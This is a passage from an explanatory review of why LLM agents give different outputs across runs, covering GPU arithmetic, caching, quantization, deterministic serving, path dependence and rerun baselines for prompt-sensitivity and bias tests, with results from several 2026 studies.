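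The paper tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero. Each model ran on 12 setups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. (The abstract calls this "up to 9% variation", which could be mistaken for the full range.) The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two ordinary models had standard deviations of 2 points or less.

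Nine points is fewer than three problems on a test of 30. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point, although over 90 percent of its responses differed between setups. As with changes in load, many differences in text cancelled out in the average.

Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation. On the 500 problems, 2.2 percent of responses differed, and accuracy on the 30 competition problems did not vary. However, 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4 percent of responses diverged.

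There is less reason to use higher precision when a tester samples at random. At a temperature of 0.7, with 16 runs per competition problem, the Qwen reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation across six setups of 1.7 points in bfloat16 and 1.2 in 32-bit. With 64 runs per problem, the 32-bit scores varied more than the bfloat16 ones. Most of this variation is probably sampling noise, which more precise arithmetic cannot reduce.

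The same settings can return different text on different types of GPU because different types add numbers in different ways. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. With LayerCast's method, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three, although the differences were usually too small to change a token. The team's own kernels, which set the order of addition by problem size alone, gave identical bits for all seven multiplications on all three GPUs. Making results independent of batch size alone does not remove the differences between GPUs, so an airline that moves its agent to newer hardware can expect some replies to change.

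Cooper and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The template that formats prompts for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical prompts contained different dates, and up to 37.6 percent of them produced different outputs on different GPUs. With the date fixed, the corresponding runs did not diverge. Comparing runs from different days therefore requires saving the full text the model received, which may include more than the tester wrote.

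### Cached computation and compressed weights

A server can also vary its arithmetic for a single user. When a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. If the next request begins with the same text, the server can reuse these numbers instead of recomputing them. This is called prefix caching, and most serving software does it by default. Agents benefit especially because they resend the whole conversation in every round, and only the end is new.

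The stored keys and values for an agent's own earlier replies can differ in their last digits from the ones a server gets by recomputing them. The stored ones were computed one token at a time, while recomputing processes many tokens together, using different kernels or splitting the sums differently.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), by Aditi Patodiya, measures how often caching changes what an agent does. In the main test, agents worked on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, with about ten requests to the model per task. The temperature was zero, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. With caching off, a second run matched the first exactly, including the probability of every token, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. Turning caching on changed the agent's text,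 and often its actions, in 36 to 91 percent of tasks.

Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits so that it fits on a cheaper machine, made run-to-run inconsistency worse. Patodiya ran Qwen2.5-7B in four formats, with the tasks in ten random orders to account for what earlier tasks leave in the cache.

| Bits per weight | Tasks that changed when caching was on |
|---|---|
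| 16 | 37.4% |
| 8 | 59.5% |
| 4 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% |

Patodiya found that compressing a model increased the numerical disturbance from caching much more than it increased the number of near-ties. The 3-bit model had only about 1.2 times as many near-ties as the 16-bit one, but caching typically changed the gap between the top two scores by 0.03 at 16 bits and by 0.16 at 4 bits. A change of 0.16 in the wrong direction would be enough to turn the refund agent's "approve" into "refuse". Almost all the tokens that changed had only a small lead over the second choice. In the 4-bit model, 14 of the 33 tokens whose lead was between 0.03 and 0.1 changed, and none of the 8,038 whose lead was above 3 did.

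To test whether the extra variation came from the rounded weights or from the arithmetic that processes them, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file. This kept their values almost unchanged but made the server use its 16-bit kernels. The share of tasks affected by caching fell to 33 percent, about the same as for the original 16-bit model. Most of the extra variation therefore came from how the serving program, llama.cpp, calculates with compressed weights, and other programs may behave differently.

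Those figures compare a run with caching to a run without it. Two runs that both used caching could also differ, because llama.cpp keeps a second store of past conversations and the first run changed what was in it. Repeating the 4-bit run changed 31 of the 80 tasks with this store at its default setting, but only one with it disabled. When Patodiya restored the cache to the same state before each maths question, every answer repeated exactly. The server followed fixed rules, but its output depended partly on its own history, which is not included in the request.

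The agents solved too few of the 80 tasks, between 1 and 19 percent, to show whether caching affects success. On easier maths questions, caching changed the text of more than 40 percent of the compressed models' answers. Across all formats, 20 out of 1,300 answers changed between right and wrong. Of these, 13 were right only with caching and 7 only without it, which is consistent with no effect on accuracy. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran on a single consumer GPU. On a busy commercial service, the cache's contents also depend on other customers, which could make the effect larger, but Patodiya did not test this.

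### Serving that repeats exactly

Fixing the order of addition, whatever else the server is doing, remedies all these causes. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for one request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical, but a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

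The two most widely used open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. These modes can slow a shared server considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, total output fell by 56 percent. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown is why people mostly use such modes for debugging.

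Newer designs lose much less speed. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324 percent compared with batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already give results that don't depend on the batch, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system chooses the kernels in advance. It took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than standard serving, while the built-in deterministic modes took between 1.7 and 10 times as long.

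Near-perfect repetition is possible outside such engineering tests. In a study of trading agents, *Who Should Be on the Panel?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on their own machines at temperature zero, with deterministic serving. In independent runs weeks apart, identical prompts returned identical replies in more than 99.8 percent of calls. But the chance of getting a different reply grows with the number of calls. If 0.2 percent of calls differed at random, an agent that made 50 calls would have about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one different reply.

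A server's deterministic mode does not always give identical scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang gave the same scores, to the last bit, when the server changed the batch, split up the prompt or reused the cache. They tested two versions of each mode. Three of the four versions passed every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma3-4B. Most mismatches in the last bit would not change a token, but they show that a tester has to check the particular model and settings. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a mathematical proof that its scores repeat. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

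### What exact repetition leaves unsolved

Deterministic serving can make an agent consistently wrong on a case where its answers used to vary. If the model scores "refuse" slightly above "approve" for a valid claim, the agent will refuse that claim every time.

Which result a deterministic system repeats also depends partly on arbitrary engineering choices. On the 1,319 maths problems, SGLang's deterministic mode and the system built by Xin and colleagues each gave the same text whether the server handled 64 problems at a time or all of them at once. But the two use different kernels, and with the Qwen model they scored 93.6 and 94.2 percent. That gap is within the range of chance, but it means at least seven problems had a right answer on one system and a wrong one on the other. An airline that updated its serving software could start consistently refusing a claim it had always approved.

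A model that repeats its answer exactly for the same input can still give a different answer when the input changes slightly. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside a model until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then changed those numbers across a grid of tiny steps, no more than 0.00000001 in each of two directions, and recorded which token ranked first. Neighbouring points on the grid had different top tokens about 16 percent of the time, in a pattern that looked like television static. No user could type so small a change, and the result applies only to near-ties. In their broader tests, most steps this small had no effect. But when two tokens are nearly tied, repeating the same input does not show how easily the answer could have been different.

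Many users cannot choose deterministic serving because they reach models through commercial interfaces, where the supplier controls the hardware, the batches and the cache. Some suppliers also restrict the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models do not support a temperature setting, and that a direct request containing one returns an error. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, accepted the setting, as did Anthropic's Claude models when their reasoning mode was off. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the same restriction applied to GPT-5-mini on Microsoft's cloud service in October 2026. The study's other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran at temperature zero.

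A tester who uses a service's default settings may not know what they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent requests without a temperature or seed to six commercial services, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and none disclosed the defaults it applied. The rules on settings also differ between models from the same supplier, so a tester has to check them for each model. If a service fixes or hides its settings, an outsider cannot tell how much of the variation comes from random sampling and how much from batching or caching, but can still measure the total by sending the same request many times.

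## How an early difference changes the rest of a run

Two runs may first differ because of random sampling or a rounding error. In either case, the difference can grow through path dependence, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

### From one search to the next

Suppose two runs at the refund desk begin by searching the airline's policies. One searches for "refund time limit" and gets a page that gives a 30-day limit. The other searches for "refund travel date" and gets a page explaining that the 30 days run from the date of travel. Each page becomes part of that run's prompt and affects every later choice. The first run counts from the date of purchase and refuses the claim, while the second looks up the travel date and approves it. After the first search, even deterministic serving would not make the runs match again, because their inputs now differ.

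In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested this mechanism on an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name into its next query and found the party. The first passage did not contain the answer, but without it the agent would not have known whom to look up.

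To find out how often a document matters in this way, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted one document that the agent had read and reran the agent from that step. They did this for 23,322 readings and compared the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns. The median change was zero on all three. About 37 percent of deletions left the agent worse off on a score that combines them, but others helped, and the final answer improved very slightly on average. A changed document can therefore make a run better or worse, and often has no effect. The agent used one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that it was not exactly repeatable even at temperature zero, so some of the changes might have appeared in a rerun with nothing deleted.

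Errors can spread by the same route. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the prompt. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the problem, but this works only if the task does not depend on older information. A refund agent still needs the order number it looked up at the start. (In trading, early choices also persist outside the prompt, because each trade changes the cash and shares available for the next.)

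### How quickly runs stop matching

A simple model shows how fast differences accumulate. Suppose two runs that have matched so far match at the next step with probability q, and that q is the same at every step. Then:

chance that the runs are still identical after n steps = q^n

| Steps | q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
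| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

An agent has a q of 0.95 if it chooses its most likely action 97.4 percent of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Even an agent this consistent will usually fail to repeat a 20-step run exactly.

In practice, q, the chance that two runs match at a given step, varies from step to step. A run with 18 steps that always match and two open choices, each with a q of 0.6, has a 36 percent chance of repeating. Its developer could remove most of the variation by giving clearer instructions for those two choices. Real runs often diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of coding runs typically differed within the first 1 percent of their text, and in Mehta's question-answering tests, agreement on actions fell after the first step.

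### Recovered and locked-in differences

The model overstates the harm, because it counts any difference as permanent. Two refund runs that read the order and the policy in opposite orders stop matching at step 1, but after step 2 they have the same facts. If runs that have diverged still reach the same result with probability s, then:

chance of the same result = q^n + (1 − q^n) × s

If q^n is 0.36 and s is 0.9, the runs agree on the result 94 percent of the time, even though they take identical actions only 36 percent of the time.

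Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software repair tasks. The runs averaged 61 steps. Two runs of that length would match throughout only 4 percent of the time if q were 0.95. But all eight runs succeeded on 77 tasks and all eight failed on 28, so the result varied on only 45 tasks.

A difference is recovered if later steps cancel its effect on the result; otherwise it is locked in. An irreversible action locks in a difference immediately. If the agent pays the wrong customer, reading the correct order afterwards does not bring the money back. An assumption the agent never revises can have an equally lasting effect. An agent that has decided to count the 30 days from the date of purchase could still correct itself, but it may interpret everything it reads later based on that decision. A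 limit on the number of steps can also lock in a difference, because a run that uses most of its steps on a wrong idea may have too few left to finish.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model keeps an early assumption after the user clarifies the request. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant writes for a board meeting. When the user explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, the assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the tone of a board presentation. In their tests, the order of the information affected success even when the content was equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8 percent when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 percent.

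Coding tasks showed the most traces of the abandoned interpretation, probably because an early assumption shapes a program's structure and is harder to remove than a phrase in a memo. One weakness of the evidence, which Lin and colleagues note, is that order effects can overlap with recency bias, the tendency to give more weight to the latest text. Another is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. Newer models may also recover better.

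### Same tools, different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Abel Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. Four tasks involved finding information, four scheduling, three calculation, and four using several different tools in sequence. The last four were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten simulated tools, which included email, a calendar and a calculator, always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the model.

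The choice and order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments passed to each tool scored 0.69.

| Model | Choice and order of tools | Arguments | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
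| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Vague requests lowered tool similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument similarity from 0.72 to 0.52. The agents' final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores may not apply to current agents.

Part of the gap between the tool and argument scores comes from how the scoring works. Suppose one run makes four calls, and another makes an extra call first and then the same four. A single insertion turns the first list of tools into the second, so the tool score is 0.8. The argument score compares calls by position, so the extra call causes each call to be compared with a different one, and the score can fall to 0.

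Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of divergence points came in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. This finding is not evidence that early steps are less stable than later ones, because the runs were short. Even the hard tasks averaged only three calls. In the simple model with a constant q of 0.95, 68 percent of the divergence points in three-step runs would come in the first two steps.

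Overall, 77 percent of runs were correct. When a model's tool sequences on a task were very similar across runs (0.90 or above), 90.2 percent of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when the sequences were less similar. Argument similarity had no clear relationship with success (the correlation was 0.12, within the range of chance). Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, since many changes made no practical difference, such as replacing "Alice" with "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters.

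Both results depend on how Yagubyan marked the runs. Skipping a required tool made a run fail and also lowered the similarity score, so some of the link between failure and low similarity comes from the marking itself. The checks on arguments were lenient. For a task that asked for the total value of the electronics in stock, the reply had to contain a number, but not the correct one.

When an agent handles a refund, changing an argument in a tool call can matter more than changing the order of the calls. Looking up the policy before the customer's order, rather than after, doesn't change the payment. But if the agent refunds $100 instead of $120, the customer is $20 short even though the tool sequence is the same. The payment software may not catch the error. In the test environment of *trajectory-judge* (2026), the refund tool checks that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded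 it, and that the amount is positive and no more than the order total, but it doesn't check what the policy allows. If a €100 order carries a 15 percent restocking fee, the tool accepts a refund of €100 as well as the correct €85.

Tool calls also often contain wrong argument values. In the calls that *Agent Seer* (2026) generated for test scenarios, the tool was right in 77 percent of records, but the arguments were all right in only 42 percent, mostly because of wrong values. Whether variation in arguments is harmless depends on the argument. An agent that uses a poor search term can search again with a better one, but a wrong payment takes effect at once.

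### What recorded runs can prove

Researchers can locate a divergence point by lining up two recorded runs. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* does this for a company's document search system and classifies the first difference as a different choice of tool or collection, a different search, different reasoning, or extra searches in one run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lines up web agents' runs by state and looks for the last state that a successful run and a failed run share. The most common mistake at that point was opening the wrong item's page.

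A divergence point is the first step where two runs differ, but that difference didn't necessarily decide the result. Runs that diverge at step 3 will usually differ at many later steps too, and any of those differences could have decided the result instead.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The runs came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use real software. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times, and 515 combinations of model and task had both successes and failures. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in a majority of successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run kept to the list. Successful and failed runs did not differ clearly in the first half, and the gap became large only towards the end. Runs that began with an unusual tool succeeded about as often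 as the rest. After a call to a tool that was not on the list, the chance that the next call was also off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points.

Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually, not because of a single early mistake. But Lee's measure uses only tool names, so opening the wrong file counts the same as opening the right one. The agents also retried the same tool after about 47 percent of errors, so several off-list calls in a row may be a single departure repeated.

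Lee calls the evidence causal because each comparison uses the same model and task, so only chance separates the runs. This rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it does not show that using unusual tools causes failure. A run that misreads its task may both choose odd tools and fail, and making it use the usual tools might not help. Lee concedes that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both the unusual tool use and the failure, and proposes branching runs from a common point to find out. Lee also estimates that restarting the runs that drift most would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, but no one restarted the runs to check this calculation.

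### Restarting runs from the same point

The cleanest test of path dependence is to restart an agent many times from the same opening steps of a run and measure how often it succeeds. The tester then adds the next step of the original run and measures again. If the success rate falls, the added step caused the fall, because everything before it was the same.

One continuation from each point is not enough to show what a step caused. If every continuation has a 50% chance of success whatever the agent does, a single pair will show success from before the step and failure from after it a quarter of the time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents on such pairs, warns that one pair cannot establish what a single action caused. Letting the agent choose its own actions after the restart also matters because, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points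 out, a step can have almost no direct effect and still have a large total effect by changing what the agent chooses at a later step.

*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) applied a version of this test to models' written reasoning, running eight continuations from each opening, and found that models struggled to recover from a flawed start. Shen and colleagues applied it to agents. They took 47 failed runs of their coding agent on tasks it had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They rebuilt the state of each run by repeating its recorded commands, and dropped about one run in four because the outputs did not match the originals. They ran 15,576 continuations in total.

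In one failed run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Of 32 continuations started after step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the bug was in a different part of the code and searched for the relevant file. Of 32 continuations started after that step, none succeeded. The search changed nothing, and the agent could have changed course at any time, but it failed because it did not revise its wrong diagnosis.

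Across the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. A single step accounted for at least half of the loss in 17 runs, while the loss was spread over more steps in the other 30, so both sudden mistakes and gradual decline occur.

In simulations, the method identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28 percent of the time. The continuations had only as many steps as the original run had left, and 31 percent ran out, so part of the decline reflects having fewer steps left. The runs were all failures on tasks where the agent's results varied, so they show that an early step can decide a result, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

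The same experiment shows how hard it is to tell from a recorded run where the agent went wrong. Shen and colleagues asked four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, to read the failed runs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the steps they named, it did not fall at all. Restarting at points chosen from the measured success rates did help. Fresh runs, limited to the remaining steps, succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for continuing the old ones. But measuring those rates took hundreds of continuations for each failed run, far too many for everyday use.

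Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, ran a similar test on a committee of five agents that debated three designs for a national health insurance system over 20 rounds. When they changed nothing, all 16 restarts reproduced the rest of the debate exactly. They then made small changes to the numbers inside the model at steps where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and followed 15 cases in which this changed the text. The wording continued to differ in all 15, but in 11 the agents' stated preferences and the final decision stayed the same. Three cases ended in a different decision. The test followed only cases where the text had already changed, so it does not show how often a small disturbance changes a decision.

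## Rewording the input compared with simply repeating it

People often phrase the same request differently, which also changes an agent's input. Suppose one customer writes "I would like to request a refund" and gets the money, while another with the same claim writes "can i have my money back" and doesn't. The agent may have refused the second customer because of the casual wording, or it may refuse some valid claims at random. A tester can't distinguish these explanations by running each request once.

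### The rerun baseline

To separate prompt sensitivity from run-to-run variation, a tester first repeats the original request unchanged and counts how often the decision changes. This count is the rerun baseline. The tester then changes only the wording, format or order of the request and counts again.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive how the two counts are related for a yes-or-no decision. If the agent approves a claim with probability p under the original wording and q under the new one, two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new wording with probability 2q(1 − q). Then:

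chance that one run of each wording differs = average of the two rerun baselines + (q − p)²

Suppose the agent approves a borderline claim 60 percent of the time in the formal wording and 70 percent in the casual one. Two formal runs then differ 48 percent of the time, two casual runs 42 percent, and a formal and a casual run 46 percent. A tester who never compared runs with the same wording might attribute all 46 points to the change in wording, but it adds only one point to the 45 percent average for same-wording pairs.

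It is just as easy to wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference. That single point comes from a 10-point rise in the approval rate, which matters a good deal to customers. Because the change in approval rate is squared, a test can easily miss it, and a count close to the baseline is weak evidence of no effect. The tester also needs to repeat both wordings. A tester who compared the 46 percent only with the formal baseline of 48 percent might conclude that rewording had made the agent steadier.

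Counting changes by direction is more informative. In this example, moving from the formal to the casual wording turns a refusal into an approval in 28 percent of pairs and an approval into a refusal in 18 percent. If the wording had no effect, the two figures would be equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this test needs only one run of each wording per claim if there are many claims. The test can miss effects that cancel out, for instance if casual wording helps business travellers and hurts families.

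A rerun baseline from one system is a poor guide to another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran a clinical agent ten times on 16 invented cases, two runs disagreed 8.7 percent of the time overall, but the rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses the same method and reports a rerun baseline beside its estimates of bias.

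### Mistaking noise for an effect

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which one agent ranks possible rare diseases and later agents check and explain the ranking. The researchers removed the later agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. None of those agents could affect the ranking, yet the share of patients whose correct disease came first typically changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. In one comparison, the result changed for 57 patients because the ranking agent had run again at a temperature of 0.3 and produced different scores. If the removed agents had run before the ranking, the researchers could have mistaken the same differences for the effect of removing them.

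Tests of bias can make the same error. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1 percent. They also re-examined an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. Compared with paraphrases of similar length, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, slightly fewer than the six or so expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level.

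Rerunning the same input measures run-to-run variation, so comparing an edited input with reruns shows whether changing the words has any effect. A paraphrase baseline also includes the effect of an arbitrary edit, so it shows whether changing the gender in the input matters more than changing any other words.

The two similar rates do not prove that gender had no effect. By the formula above, a 9-point shift in the probability of each answer would produce an excess of 0.8 points, although the formula applies only loosely to questions with more than two options. Yang, Levy and colleagues found that counting changed answers was a much weaker test than comparing the model's probabilities, since the answer stays the same when its probability falls from 95 to 85 percent. They found gender bias when they tested the direction of the changes in a task in which models infer people's occupations from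 short biographies.

### What current models show

Most of the early evidence concerned single replies from older models. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews studies from 2021 to 2024 in which the format of a prompt, the order of its examples or an irrelevant sentence changed the answers. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could shift accuracy by tens of points.

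Later models are still sensitive to rewording, though less so to some changes. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which now have successors, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude. Paraphrases lowered it by up to 5.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.4 for Claude. These figures are for the worst version in each group, averaged over the benchmarks, and they ran each version once. The worst of several runs tends to fall below the original score even if wording has no effect, so part of each drop may be luck. The researchers also found that a single change of wording altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases, but a plain rerun would also reorder models with similar scores.

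Zhang and Guo tested agents built on ten mostly small models, using 1,530 maths and general knowledge questions and about 11,150 rewritten versions of them. After matching for the size of the edit, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer more often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence, by 19.7 percentage points. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points. They compared one run of each rewritten version with one run of the original, so each rate of changed answers includes run-to-run variation. Subtracting one rate from the other removes most of that variation, and sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The first action usually stayed the same, and the written reasoning began to diverge at the second step.

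Paraphrases did little harm in Romanou and colleagues' study, which measured average accuracy, but the most harm in Zhang and Guo's, which counted every changed answer. Average accuracy can miss changes because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. The quality of the paraphrases may also have contributed to the difference, since Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them, while Zhang and Guo used a model with only 3 billion parameters, which is more likely to alter the meaning by accident.

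The June 2026 working paper by Raj and colleagues, published by the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, sets out a method for separating sampling from wording. The tester runs the original prompt several times and the reworded prompts several times, scores how alike each pair of trajectories is, and calculates:

gap = similarity among original runs + similarity among reworded runs − 2 × similarity between original and reworded runs

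If rewording makes no difference, an original run is as similar to a reworded run as to another original run, and the gap averages zero. For a yes-or-no result, where similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the gap equals 2(q − p)². This is twice the wording term in the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues, so the two methods measure the same thing.

Raj and colleagues tested two agents, one using GPT-5-mini and the other Kimi-K2, on 500 software repair tasks, 64 data transformation tasks and 500 tasks that required choosing the right function. They ran each prompt three times. When they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added noise such as typos, pairs of runs agreed on success or failure 75 to 90 percent of the time. These figures do not separate the effect of rewording from the variation between runs of the same prompt. When the Kimi-K2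 agent had to write its answers in XML instead of JSON (two common data formats), its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, a drop far too large to be due to chance, because it kept producing invalid XML.

Numerical estimates of the two shares are rare and, as the test of creative tasks described earlier found, depend on what the tester scores. *ReJump* (2025), which uses a language model to map the steps in another model's reasoning, defines prompt sensitivity as a ratio:

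prompt sensitivity = standard deviation across wordings / standard deviation across reruns

A ratio near 1 means that rewording changes the result about as much as repetition does. *ReJump* uses three wordings and three reruns, too few for a precise ratio. If wording had no effect and the results followed a bell curve, the ratio would still exceed 2 in one comparison out of five.

### When a client's answer changes

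A change in the input can also carry real information. In October 2026, Nandi and three co-authors published a study in which seven models acted as financial advisers to 800 real US households. Each prompt gave a household's age, education, income, wealth and stated willingness to take financial risk, on a four-level scale from none to substantial. The models recommended what percentage of its financial assets the household should hold in stocks.

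The households had answered the same question in 2007 and 2009. The researchers gave each model both answers in separate prompts and kept every other fact at its 2007 value. For the first 200 households, they also sent each prompt twice as a rerun baseline. The table shows the average change in recommended stock share, in percentage points.

| Model | Same prompt twice | 2007 answer and 2009 answer | Only households whose answer changed |
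|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

About six in ten households gave the same answer both times, so their two prompts were identical and any change in advice was run-to-run variation. The last column excludes these households, so its figures are more than twice as large as those in the column before it.

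A client who refuses all risk should get different advice from one who welcomes it, so these changes are not a wording effect. The study tests how heavily the models rely on the client's answer about risk, which people do not give consistently, and finds that they rely on it very heavily. In a further test with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth.

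To judge how much reliance would be reasonable, the researchers used a standard correction for unreliable measurements. The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile explained 21 percent of the variation in the answer. The share of a change in the answer that an adviser should believe is then:

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

By this standard, the models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. The calculation treats every change of answer as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, and some people had probably become more cautious. It also assumes that a model shows its full response to the client's attitude when told that the answer is very reliable. With a reliability of 0.8, higher than any the researchers knew of for a single question, six models still overreacted by 30 to 50 percent,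 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close to the standard.

Nandi's team also tested true rewording, using prompts that stressed the adviser's legal duty to the client, put the profile in the client's own voice, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. These versions changed the average swing between the two risk answers by −1.4 to +2.5 points. Five of the 21 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance would produce about one, so wording had a small effect. The test compared only the swings, not the advice itself, so it would miss a rewording that added five points to every client's stock share.

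### When a summary replaces the full text

Agents often shorten long documents before using them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how this affects financial judgements. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. For each text, they estimated whether it pointed to a fall of more than 5 percent in the next quarter's return, a rise of more than 5 percent, or something in between. Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, an investment newsletter, calls these outcomes sell, buy and hold, although the prompt asked for the text's implications, not a recommendation.

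| Comparison | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two single readings of the full text | 9.8% differ | 9.5% differ |
| Full text read again, using averaged readings | 7.0% differ | 5.7% differ |
| Full text and a 20-point summary, using averaged readings | 31.5% differ | 24.9% differ |

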